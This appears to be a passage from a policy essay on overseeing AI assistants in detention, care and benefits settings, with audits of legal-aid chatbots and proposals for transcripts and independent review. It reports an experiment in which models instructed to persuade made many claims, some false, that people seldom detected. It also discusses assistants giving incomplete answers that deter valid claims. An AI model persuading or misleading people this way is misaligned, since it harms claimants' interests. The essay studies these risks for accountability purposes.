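Congress then weakened their position on the detention ombudsman. A spending bill before Congress in January 2026 cut the office's $28.6 million budget to zero, according to Federal News Network's *Countdown until partial shutdown* (2026). The office closed after the president signed the department's funding law on 30 April. Homeland Security said Congress had shut it down, but the law did not require this, as NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) pointed out. GAO notes that the ombudsman's post still exists in statute. So do the other two offices, but there is no sign that the department has rehired their staff.

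### What remains

As this oversight shrank, the average number of people held in immigration detention rose by more than 50% in a year, to 61,817, according to GAO's *Immigration Detention*, a second report under that title from November 2026. The report also found that some inspections had become less frequent, that ICE relied more on facilities inspecting themselves, and that the agency had not worked out how these changes affected conditions. ICE now inspects most facilities every year or every other year instead of twice a year, according to CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year*.

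Deaths in custody reached a record high. The department attributes this to the larger number of detainees, and nobody has shown how many deaths the ombudsman might have prevented. But the official ratings do not seem to have declined, and Newhouse (2026), in *‘Life-and-death implications’*, reports a watchdog group's analysis that found more "superior" ratings during the same period.

Homeland Security's inspector general still makes unannounced visits. In January 2026, inspectors went to a Florida camp known as "Alligator Alcatraz" and photographed a small metal enclosure that staff had reportedly used to hold people for up to two hours. A web form probably would not have produced this evidence. But the report came out almost eight months later, on 11 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *Oversight Reports Echo HRW Findings on US Immigration Abuses* (2026). By then the camp had closed,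 so the report came too late to help the people held there.

### AI tools already in use

Most of the AI tools that institutions have described publicly help staff watch or assess people. Securus, a large US prison phone company, trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. In late 2025 it said it was piloting AI that scans calls, texts and emails for signs of planned crimes. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice announced in July 2025 that it would use AI to predict which prisoners might become violent and to search messages on seized phones.

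Some care homes in Australia and Britain use PainChek, an app that analyses a resident's face for signs of pain and combines the result with a carer's observations. It can help people with dementia who can't say they are in pain. Other homes use sensors that listen at night and alert staff to unusual sounds. New York State has given hundreds of older people a talking companion device called ElliQ, but these users live in their own homes and can phone anyone they like.

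In October 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a non-binding recommendation that prisons and probation services should use AI only where necessary and proportionate, and that AI should not replace human contact between staff and the people they supervise. It also says that people should be able to complain and get a human review of decisions that affect their rights, and that independent bodies should be able to inspect the systems. A practical problem remains for any assistant, because a prisoner who asks it how to report an officer has already revealed a plan to complain.

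### An assistant behind a locked door

Suppose a detention centre puts an assistant on its tablets to explain how to see a doctor, ask for an interpreter or make a complaint. An ombudsman who tested the software only from an office would not learn that staff keep the tablets in a cupboard or that people in solitary confinement never get one. Visitors should arrive unannounced, pick up a tablet on the wing and ask it questions in the languages people there speak. They should also ask detainees in private what the assistant has told them, and speak to enough people that staff can't guess who complained.

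The tablet would need a separate way to reach the ombudsman. It could encrypt each message so that only the ombudsman's office could open it. Staff might still see that one tablet sent something at 9.40 p.m. and remember who was holding it. To prevent this, every tablet could send a message of the same size each night, blank unless someone had written a complaint.

These nightly messages would also let the ombudsman detect interference. An institution can always switch off its own network, but if 80 of 100 tablets stopped sending them, the ombudsman would know by morning and could send someone. Visits, phone calls and post would also have to continue, since only about 2% of complaints to the US detention ombudsman came through the web form when people had a choice.

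Ordinary conversations with the assistant need protection too. Auditors need logs to find wrong answers, but a prison could use the same logs to identify people who are about to complain. Staff should be able to open a conversation only for a specific safety reason, and the system should record who opened it and when. The ombudsman could then compare those records and the dates of complaints with what happened to each person afterwards.

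Suppose 200 prisoners complain in a year and staff put 18 of them in solitary confinement within two weeks of their complaints. If 4% of similar prisoners go to solitary in any two-week period, the expected number is eight, and 18 or more would happen by chance about once in 800 times. This would give the ombudsman good reason to read the 18 files and interview those prisoners in private. It would not prove reprisal, because people who complain may already be in conflict with staff.

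A care home would need different arrangements. A voice assistant in a shared room offers little privacy, and a resident with dementia may not remember what she asked. If she can't consent to an ombudsman hearing the recording, someone else may have to decide for her, possibly the relative she was complaining about. The Older Americans Act deals with a similar problem over paper records. If a guardian refuses access to them and the ombudsman's representative has good reason to think the guardian is acting against the resident's interests, the state ombudsman can approve access anyway.

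## AI advocates run by ombudsmen and legal aid bodies

An independent body could give people an AI assistant that works for them, instead of overseeing the institution's own assistant, which takes inspectors, logs and legal powers. The new assistant could explain how to complain, check an agency's answer against the law, or draft, file and follow up an appeal for someone. Several tools already explain how to complain, and a few help staff with checking or drafting, but no ombudsman or legal aid body appears to have one that files appeals by itself.

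Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, proposed something similar for the commercial internet. They expect large technology companies to offer AI agents that shop, search and communicate for people while serving the companies' interests. They would prefer "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for them, as a lawyer does for a client. A benefits agency's assistant also answers to the agency rather than to its user, although it isn't selling anything.

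### The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's assistant

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates complaints about councils and care providers in England. It launched a chatbot on its website on 12 January 2026, according to Carey in *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants*. The chatbot explains how to complain to a council or to the Ombudsman, and what the Ombudsman can look at. Amerdeep Clarke, the Ombudsman, promised in *Introducing the new virtual assistant* (2026) that people would still make every decision on a complaint.

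*LGSCO Chatbot*, a transparency record published in July 2026, describes the chatbot run by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Talkative supplies the software, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot searches the Ombudsman's website and any documents staff have added, about five megabytes in all, and should reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. Staff monitor it daily and review its unanswered questions every week. Four managers can read the conversations, which the system deletes after a month.

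The chatbot handles between 1,000 and 2,000 interactions a month. The record contains no accuracy figures. The office judges the chatbot mainly by how much work it saves, for example by reducing calls and premature complaints (those from people who haven't yet complained to the council).

That measure could hide mistakes. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that the Ombudsman can't look at her complaint and she gives up, the office receives one call fewer and the chatbot seems to have worked. She can still complain and have a person review her case, but only if she doubts the chatbot's answer. The office could look for such errors by reading a sample of the conversations in which the chatbot turned people away, but it would have to do so within the month.

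Other ombudsmen have similar tools. Alberta's ombudsman has an online Complaint Checker that helps people find out whether the office can investigate their complaint, according to the Western Standard's *Alberta ombudsman reports record complaints as cases rise 15%*. The NSW Ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) mentions an AI assistant for the public and requires the office to be able to take any AI tool offline promptly.

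### Advice tools with published results

Legal Aid of North Carolina, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, launched a chatbot called LIA in July 2024. The organization's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025) reports over 15,000 conversations about subjects such as evictions and benefits. LIA answers only from documents that legal aid staff have approved. Staff can edit these documents in Word, and they added disaster relief information within days of Hurricane Helene. Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) released a new version that November.

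Keith Porcaro's students at Duke University audited LIA's first six months and later audited a chatbot that Nevada's courts offer to people without lawyers in family cases. In the Nevada audit, summarised in Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), the students rated answers from 1,462 user sessions. About 46% were correct and gave the user a practical next step, while 1% were wrong or misleading enough to cause harm. The rest fell in between. If LIA had the same rate of harmful answers, its 15,000 conversations would include about 150 of them.

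People's Law School, a legal education charity in British Columbia, tested its chatbot, Beagle+, on 42 difficult questions from real people. *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes how three lawyers rated the answers for safety and for value to the user. In the first configuration, from September 2023, 35 answers were safe and one was very valuable. An October version gave 41 safe answers, but still only one that was very valuable, which shows that a chatbot can avoid dangerous mistakes and still be of little use. By November, 25 answers were very valuable and 41 were safe, but the lawyers rated the remaining one "very unsafe".

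Advisers can also use these tools on a client's behalf. At Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities in England and Wales, they can put a client's question to Caddy, an AI tool that searches trusted websites and drafts an answer. A supervisor must approve the draft before the adviser uses it. In a trial, 80% of the drafts needed no changes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy*. Answers took about four minutes instead of ten. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* attributes some of the failures to vague questions and to Caddy having only two websites to search.

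*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a benefits chatbot with 125 caseworkers in the United States. Seeing the chatbot's answers made the caseworkers about 40% more accurate on invented client questions, with the largest gains on hard questions. In a 14-week pilot, however, only about 65% of the caseworkers who had the chatbot used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, and use declined over time. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, also ran the study, though with co-authors from two universities.

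### Checking the law and drafting documents

An advocate that checks an agency's answer has to compare it with a legal rule and show the user where the rule comes from. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for courts that works this way (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). A court can enter a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, so there may be nobody to point out defects in the claim. The tool goes through a fixed list of legal requirements and quotes the relevant passage from the court papers for each one. Reviewers who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. It cut errors by up to 62% on some requirements that involved searching many documents.

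*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system closer to what a claimant needs. The system compares the reasons California gives for food benefit decisions with the state's written rules. The researchers chose 50 contested cases about matters such as income, residency and student status.

Some organisations also use AI drafting tools, but staff check the results. A British debt charity tested a tool that drafts letters confirming the advice clients received. Of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send and another 47% needed only a few minutes' editing, according to the Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*. In March 2026, about a dozen staff at a public agency in Riverside County, California, were trying an AI agent that fills in benefit applications (Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant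 shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026)). Nava, which built the agent, says caseworkers review each form and submit it themselves.

### A student refused food benefits

Suppose a woman in California studies half-time at a community college, works ten hours a week and has a four-year-old daughter. The county refuses her food benefits because she is a student. When she asks the county's AI assistant about the refusal, it replies that she is ineligible because students must work at least 20 hours a week.

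The assistant has described only one of the exemptions. Federal rules exclude most people who study at least half-time, but they also exempt a student who is responsible for a household member under six. An advocate AI would start with the refusal notice, see that the reason was student status, and ask her about each exemption in turn. Until then she might not have mentioned her daughter, because she had no reason to think it mattered. The advocate would cite the rule and draft a request for a hearing:

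> I am asking for a hearing about your notice of 1 September, which refused me CalFresh because I am a student. My daughter is four and lives with me, and I am responsible for her care. This exempts me from the student restriction under 7 CFR 273.5(b)(8). I enclose her birth certificate and proof of our address. Please send me the documents you used to decide my case.

California allows 90 days to request a hearing, so the advocate would tell her to send the letter by 30 November. With her permission, it could file the letter and then check whether the county had replied. She would still have to meet the income limit. If she had asked the assistant first and never applied, the advocate should help her apply instead.

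### How the advocate could get it wrong

The advocate might repeat the county's mistake if both used the same model. LIA ran on Anthropic's Claude in mid-2025, and Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes a Claude-based tool that answers caseworkers' questions about food benefits. Suppose an agency's assistant overlooks the childcare exemption in 5% of the conversations where it applies. If the advocate has the same error rate but its errors are independent, both will miss the exemption in 25 of every 10,000 such conversations. If their errors are correlated, and the advocate misses it in half the conversations where the agency's assistant did, both will miss it in 250.

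A list of exemptions written by lawyers would probably help more than switching to another company's model, because the software would have to include a question about the woman's daughter even if the model didn't generate one.

The list also has to be current. During the pandemic, Congress let more students claim food benefits, including some whose families couldn't contribute to their college costs, but that ended in 2023. An advocate using a guide from that period would send students to hearings they were bound to lose.

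The missing case file is a harder problem. The refusal notice is often the only explanation a claimant can see, but the county may also have recorded that she missed an interview or that her household's income was too high. The advocate could then write a convincing appeal that does not address the county's other objection. An ombudsman can often compel an agency to produce the file, while a legal aid body usually needs the client's consent and has to wait for the agency to send it.

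### Neutrality and advocacy

An ombudsman who offered all three services would soon face a conflict. If the office's AI told the woman that the county had broken the law, the office would have taken a position on her complaint before hearing from the county. Agencies cooperate with ombudsmen partly because they expect a fair hearing. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *New Ombudsman strategy aims to turn complaints into catalyst* promises users both "fair and impartial justice" and "AI-enabled pathways".

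An ombudsman can help people with a form and remain neutral. The agency has lawyers and complaint handlers, so helping someone put the dates in order and say what they want mostly makes up for a disadvantage. But an ombudsman's assistant should pass the work of arguing that the agency misapplied a regulation to an advice charity, with the user's permission. Legal aid lawyers and the US taxpayer advocate, by contrast, have a duty to take the client's side. The taxpayer advocate's office has begun to use AI agents.

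The assistant can also be unfair to the complainant. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, insists that AI should play no part in deciding whether her office can accept a complaint, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. The English chatbot comes close to playing such a part when it tells people whether the office can investigate their complaint.

### More complaints, and longer ones

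Ombudsmen are already receiving more complaints, and several attribute the rise partly to AI. The European Ombudsman received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, up 54%, and opened 492 inquiries, up 19%, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Most of the complaints fell outside the office's mandate, and it has about 75 staff to sort through them.

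Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service expected 228,600 new complaints in 2026–27, 15% more than it had budgeted, and 273,100 the following year (LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*). It named AI and the cost of living as causes. In South Africa, the National Financial Ombud now gets complaints of 150 pages or more, some citing court cases that don't exist, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*.

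AI can't explain all of the growth in complaints. Alberta's written complaints rose by 41% in 2025–26, and complaints about adult social care in England rose by 22% (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually*). Neither office's announcement attributed the rise to AI.

More complaints may also mean that more people with good cases are coming forward. One Welsh council thought AI had contributed to a rise in second-stage social services complaints from four to 20 in a year. It fully or partly upheld 14 of the 19 it decided, according to Lewis in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the rise came mostly from baseless complaints.

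An AI advocate that knows the rules could reduce some of an ombudsman's work. Staff at the Welsh ombudsman's office complained that AI tools misstate the office's powers, and that people come to the office before complaining to the public body (Haines, in *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints*). A dedicated assistant could correct both errors and keep a complaint to one page.

But the advocate would also have to recognise a weak case, because a well-written complaint doesn't seem to be enough to win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after ChatGPT's release. In two large categories of these cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints whose style suggested AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. The study can't show that AI caused either difference. People with weaker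 cases may have been more likely to use it.

### Who answers for a wrong draft

If the AI advocate cites the wrong rule and the woman loses her appeal, someone has to be held responsible. LIA carries a disclaimer that it isn't a lawyer and can't give legal advice, which partly protects Legal Aid of North Carolina from claims that it is practising law improperly. Such a disclaimer would be much less convincing on a tool that had applied a regulation to her circumstances and written her appeal. Porcaro argues that users shouldn't be solely responsible for catching mistakes before they file.

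Citizens Advice handles this better, because a supervisor approves what Caddy writes. If a legal aid body produced 2,000 drafts a month and a lawyer spent ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time posts. The body could reduce this work by having lawyers check every appeal but only a sample of simple explanations. It should also insure itself against mistakes in the drafts, as it does for its lawyers' own work.

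An agent that files appeals by itself would need a further safeguard. Kapoor and colleagues suggest giving agents credentials that identify who is responsible for them and can certify a duty to the user. An agency could then confirm that an appeal came from an authorised advocate and know whom to contact about an error.

### Money from the state being challenged

A government that funds an advocate can cut that funding when the appeals become expensive. The Welsh ombudsman's office warned in October 2025 that its funding would fall to 75% of the previous year's level if the Welsh parliament failed to pass a budget by April. Even without a budget crisis, a minister might prefer to fund an assistant that explains the complaints procedure over one that finds exemptions.

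A tool can remain independent even if the state helped build it. A unit of the British government helped build Caddy, but its code is open, so the charity could keep using it if the government withdrew. It would still have to pay for a model and the supervisors.

Private funding also carries risks, because it can end before the law next changes. A donor paid for LIA, and a $1.5 million grant from Google supported the form-filling agent in California. Kapoor and colleagues have a similar concern about models, and want openly available ones so that an advocate doesn't depend on a company whose strategy may change.

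British Columbia has a steadier funding arrangement. People's Law School received support for the original Beagle from the Law Foundation of BC, which gets most of its income from interest on money that lawyers hold for clients. Ministers don't set that income each year, although it falls when interest rates do.

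## Why a conversation is harder to oversee than a decision

The student in California could show an AI advocate her refusal notice. Someone who asks an agency's assistant about a benefit and then decides not to claim it has no such document, and may not suspect that anything went wrong. Ombudsmen and courts developed their procedures around decisions, and a conversation can lack most of what those procedures require.

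### A tax credit that nobody refused

In the US, the IRS pays the Earned Income Tax Credit to people with low earnings, even if they owe no tax. Cauble (2026) describes the automated "EITC Assistant" on the agency's website, which tells people whether they are eligible and estimates their credit. Suppose the IRS replaced it with a conversational assistant. In February 2026, a 45-year-old former bus driver with a young daughter asks, "My only income is the disability pension from my old employer. Can I get the credit?" The assistant answers that he needs earned income, which includes wages and self-employment income but generally not pensions.

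All of this is true, but payments from an employer's disability retirement plan count as earned income until the age at which the person could have retired without the disability. With one child, the driver might be due more than $4,000, but he closes the window and doesn't claim it.

An ombudsman normally begins with what the agency decided and when, but here the IRS made no decision. The only decision was the driver's own. A refusal letter would have started an appeal period and told him how to appeal. He generally has about three years to claim a past year's credit, but nothing prompts him to do so. If he learns about the disability rule in the summer of 2029, it will be too late to claim the credit for 2025.

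The driver and the agency would both have a copy of a letter, but the driver has only his memory of the chat. The agency may have a log, if it hasn't deleted it. He might remember the assistant telling him that pensions don't count, while the log shows "generally do not". Whether the answer was false or just incomplete would then depend on the word "generally".

The driver would also have to know that he had lost something. People who receive a refusal know that the agency has turned them down, but the driver thinks he got a quick, polite answer and would probably rate it as helpful.

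Finally, investigators can usually reconstruct an agency's practice from its manuals and files. An assistant's answer may depend on the exact wording of the question and on a configuration that has since changed. In small tests of prompts that officials might write, Marsh found that details about the intended audience could reverse a chatbot's assessment of evidence, even when the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. If the driver had written "I retired on disability", he might have got the full rule. An investigator who retyped the driver's original question in 2027 and got a complete answer would learn little about what the assistant told the driver in 2026.

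### Answers that were true but too narrow

The driver is invented, but Blank and Osofsky found similar answers in tools that US agencies were already using (*Automated Agencies*, 2023). The two law professors reviewed automated guidance across the federal government and interviewed officials in autumn 2021.

One of the tools was Emma, the immigration agency's chatbot, which had answered more than 35 million questions. Blank and Osofsky asked it whether permanent residents could leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. That is correct, but the answer left out that an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence a person needs to become a citizen. That warning was on a page several clicks away.

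Users of the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant answer a fixed series of questions. The parents of a student with a swimming scholarship might answer that the scholarship is payment for services, because their daughter has to compete. They would then get the result that the money is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, the scholarship may be tax-free if she would keep it even if she were too injured to swim.

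Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity", which means presenting complicated law as simple without changing the law. Leaflets do it too, but Blank and Osofsky think it has more influence in an automated tool.

The officials interviewed were mostly unworried. One insisted that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. On this view, the tool could go wrong only by matching a question to the wrong topic, so Emma's answer about the eight-month trip would count as a success. An assistant built on a language model writes new sentences for each user, so an agency can't even have its lawyers approve every answer in advance.

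### When an agency can go back on its advice

US agencies can usually depart from informal advice, even if someone has relied on it. In the Supreme Court's leading decision, *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder had asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. Otherwise a clerk could change the law by mistake, and agencies might protect themselves by giving less advice.

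The same applies to automated tools. In one of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a car salesman answers the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions and gets the answer that he can deduct the cost of a business degree. The IRS has challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others, and it could still challenge his. If it imposed a penalty for negligence, he could not use the tool's answer to show that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, because the tool is not among the sources listed in the regulations. Cauble (2025) also notes in *Exceptional Cases* that people misled by informal guidance have little legal recourse. Richer taxpayers can pay for a lawyer, or for a private ruling that generally binds the IRS.

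Blank and Osofsky did their study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to federal procedure. ACUS's non-binding *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) advises agencies to give users a dated record of each conversation and to be open about unsettled law. An agency that reserves the right to depart from a tool's answers should announce this prominently, including in the record. ACUS asks agencies only to "consider" whether relying on the tool in good faith should be a defence against penalties.

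The law on reliance would make little difference to the driver, because Congress authorised his credit and he doesn't need to hold the IRS to a promise. His problem is finding out about the disability rule in time. In *United States v. Brockamp* (1997), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot extend the deadline for claiming tax refunds out of fairness. Congress later made an exception for people too ill to manage their finances, but that exception would not cover someone who got an incomplete answer.

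### Wrong advice as maladministration

Ombudsmen can deal with his kind of case more easily because they don't have to decide whether the advice was binding. The British Parliamentary Ombudsman's published principles expect public bodies to give information that is complete as well as accurate. The finding about the company pension leaflets, for example, depended on a missing warning. Australia's federal scheme for compensating people harmed by defective administration covers incorrect or ambiguous advice.

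An ombudsman with such a case would ask whether a competent official who heard the words "disability pension" would have mentioned the exception. If the agency's staff manual includes the exception, the agency would struggle to defend the answer. The ombudsman could then recommend compensation equal to the lost credit, even if the law barred a late claim. But the driver would still have to complain, and the United States has no general federal ombudsman. The taxpayer advocate could help him file in time, but could not restore his right to claim after the deadline.

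### What the persuasion experiments found

Like a leaflet, an assistant can leave out a rule, but it can also respond to each of the reader's doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people on how well current models change people's minds. The preprint, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, first appeared in June.

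In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did.

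In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. A model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. How much participants suspected a persuader of making things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

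The researchers had instructed these models to persuade, whereas an agency normally instructs its assistant to inform. The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics or charity. None was deciding whether to claim a benefit, or thought the replies came from a government agency. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The experiments therefore don't show that government assistants talk people out of claiming, or that they could if an agency told them to try.

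The fading is less reassuring in the driver's case because an answer can affect his tax return even if he believes it only until he files. If people rarely notice false claims, they are even less likely to notice a missing one. Shorter answers might make an assistant less persuasive but would leave less room for exceptions. The officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed already wanted "super concise" answers because they believed users don't read long ones.

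An independent office could use a similar experiment to measure an assistant's influence. It could give volunteers the facts of a fictional claimant who qualifies for a benefit and ask how likely they would be to claim it. Half would then use the assistant and half would talk to a benefits adviser, and all would answer the question again. If the assistant made people less willing to claim, the office would have evidence of harm even if everything the assistant said was true.

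### The rules that developers build into their models

Companies that develop language models give users some protection that agencies are not supposed to remove. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, from "operators" such as an agency that builds an assistant on Claude, and from users.

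Under Anthropic's rules, an operator can limit Claude to certain subjects, have it withhold information and give it another name, but may not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It also should not deceive them in ways that could seriously harm them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

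OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar order of authority, in which the company's strictest rules override instructions from both developers (its term for operators) and users. Many of its other rules are defaults. In a 2025 edition of the Model Spec, developers could override the default rule against misleading users by withholding important information.

Suppose an agency orders its assistant never to discuss appeals. Under Anthropic's rules, a user who asks about appealing should at least learn that the assistant can't help with that. A user who doesn't know that appeals exist won't ask, and so won't learn even that. The driver's conversation probably breaks neither company's rules, because nobody ordered the assistant to leave out the disability exception, and it may have relied on a short summary page. The developers' rules therefore protect users better when an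 agency withholds information deliberately than when it does so through carelessness.

The advantage of these rules over an independent office is that they apply during the conversation and to every agency that uses the model. But they can't replace the office, because the developer sells its model to the agency and can rewrite the rules. Askell and Carlsmith expect their text to change in important ways, and OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not announce every update in a blog post. Lawfare left open whether outside examiners would get any real authority to amend Anthropic's text.

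Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. A government might well buy one of these specialised models. Above all, neither company's rules provide for anyone to investigate the driver's case or get him his $4,000. An ombudsman could still treat the rules as a minimum standard and test whether the assistant meets it.

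### Transcripts

A dated transcript would give the driver the same record as the agency. Blank and Osofsky report that the Interactive Tax Assistant did not offer a downloadable one before ACUS made its recommendation in 2022. The agency could add a code identifying the configuration in use that day and a digital signature that would let an ombudsman tell whether anyone had altered the text.

The driver could not tell from a transcript that the answer was incomplete, but the following year he might show it to an adviser who knows the disability rule. ACUS also recommends a public, searchable archive of changes to a tool's content. If the agency added the disability rule to the tool in May, anyone with an earlier transcript could learn from the archive that the answer had changed.

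### Answers that bind the agency

Blank and Osofsky would make some answers binding. If a tool gives everyone the same statement, people should be able to hold the agency to it. An answer that depends on facts the user entered should protect the user only against penalties, because people could enter false facts to get the answer they want. The two kinds of answer are harder to separate in a conversation, as with the driver, who typed in his circumstances but got a general statement.

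Suppose an assistant wrongly approves a deduction for 10,000 people, who each underpay their tax by $500. If the IRS had to honor the answer, it would lose $5 million in tax. Waiving the usual 20% penalty instead would cost at most $1 million and would still spare people from punishment for following official advice.

Neither rule would help the driver, because binding the IRS to "pensions generally do not count" would give him nothing and he owes no penalty. He would benefit more from a law that let people claim late if they could show the agency's assistant had left out a rule that applied to them.

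### Referral to the advocate

ACUS recommends that a tool put users in touch with a person if it can't answer a question or they have trouble using it. Neither condition applies to the driver, who got an answer without difficulty. It would be better to refer users whenever a reply suggests that they don't qualify. The assistant could then offer the driver a free check by the taxpayer advocate's office and, if he agreed, send the office the conversation so that he didn't have to explain everything again.

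This could create a lot of work for the advocate's office, which is already short of staff. If 1% of the IRS's 27 million voicebot calls ended with such a reply and one caller in ten accepted the offer, the office would receive 27,000 extra cases a year, an increase of about 12% over fiscal year 2025. It could start with the benefits people most often fail to claim. Some people who need the check would still decline it because they believe the assistant.

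### Continuous sampling

The office could review a random sample of conversations, and draw a new one whenever the configuration changes, without relying on the driver to notice anything. But its staff would need to see his question as well as the reply. "Pensions generally do not count" is an adequate answer for a 70-year-old with an ordinary pension but not for him, and software that only compared replies with the agency's summary page would approve it in both cases.

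Reading people's conversations without asking each of them intrudes on their privacy, even if the agency first removes their names. The office should publish how it selects conversations and who reads them, and should not give the agency information it could use against a claimant.

When the office finds an omission, the agency can write only to the users it can identify. Many will have asked anonymously, so the assistant should let people leave an email address to be used only for corrections. If the office found the omission by May 2026, the driver would still have almost three years to claim, but the agency would need a way to tell him.
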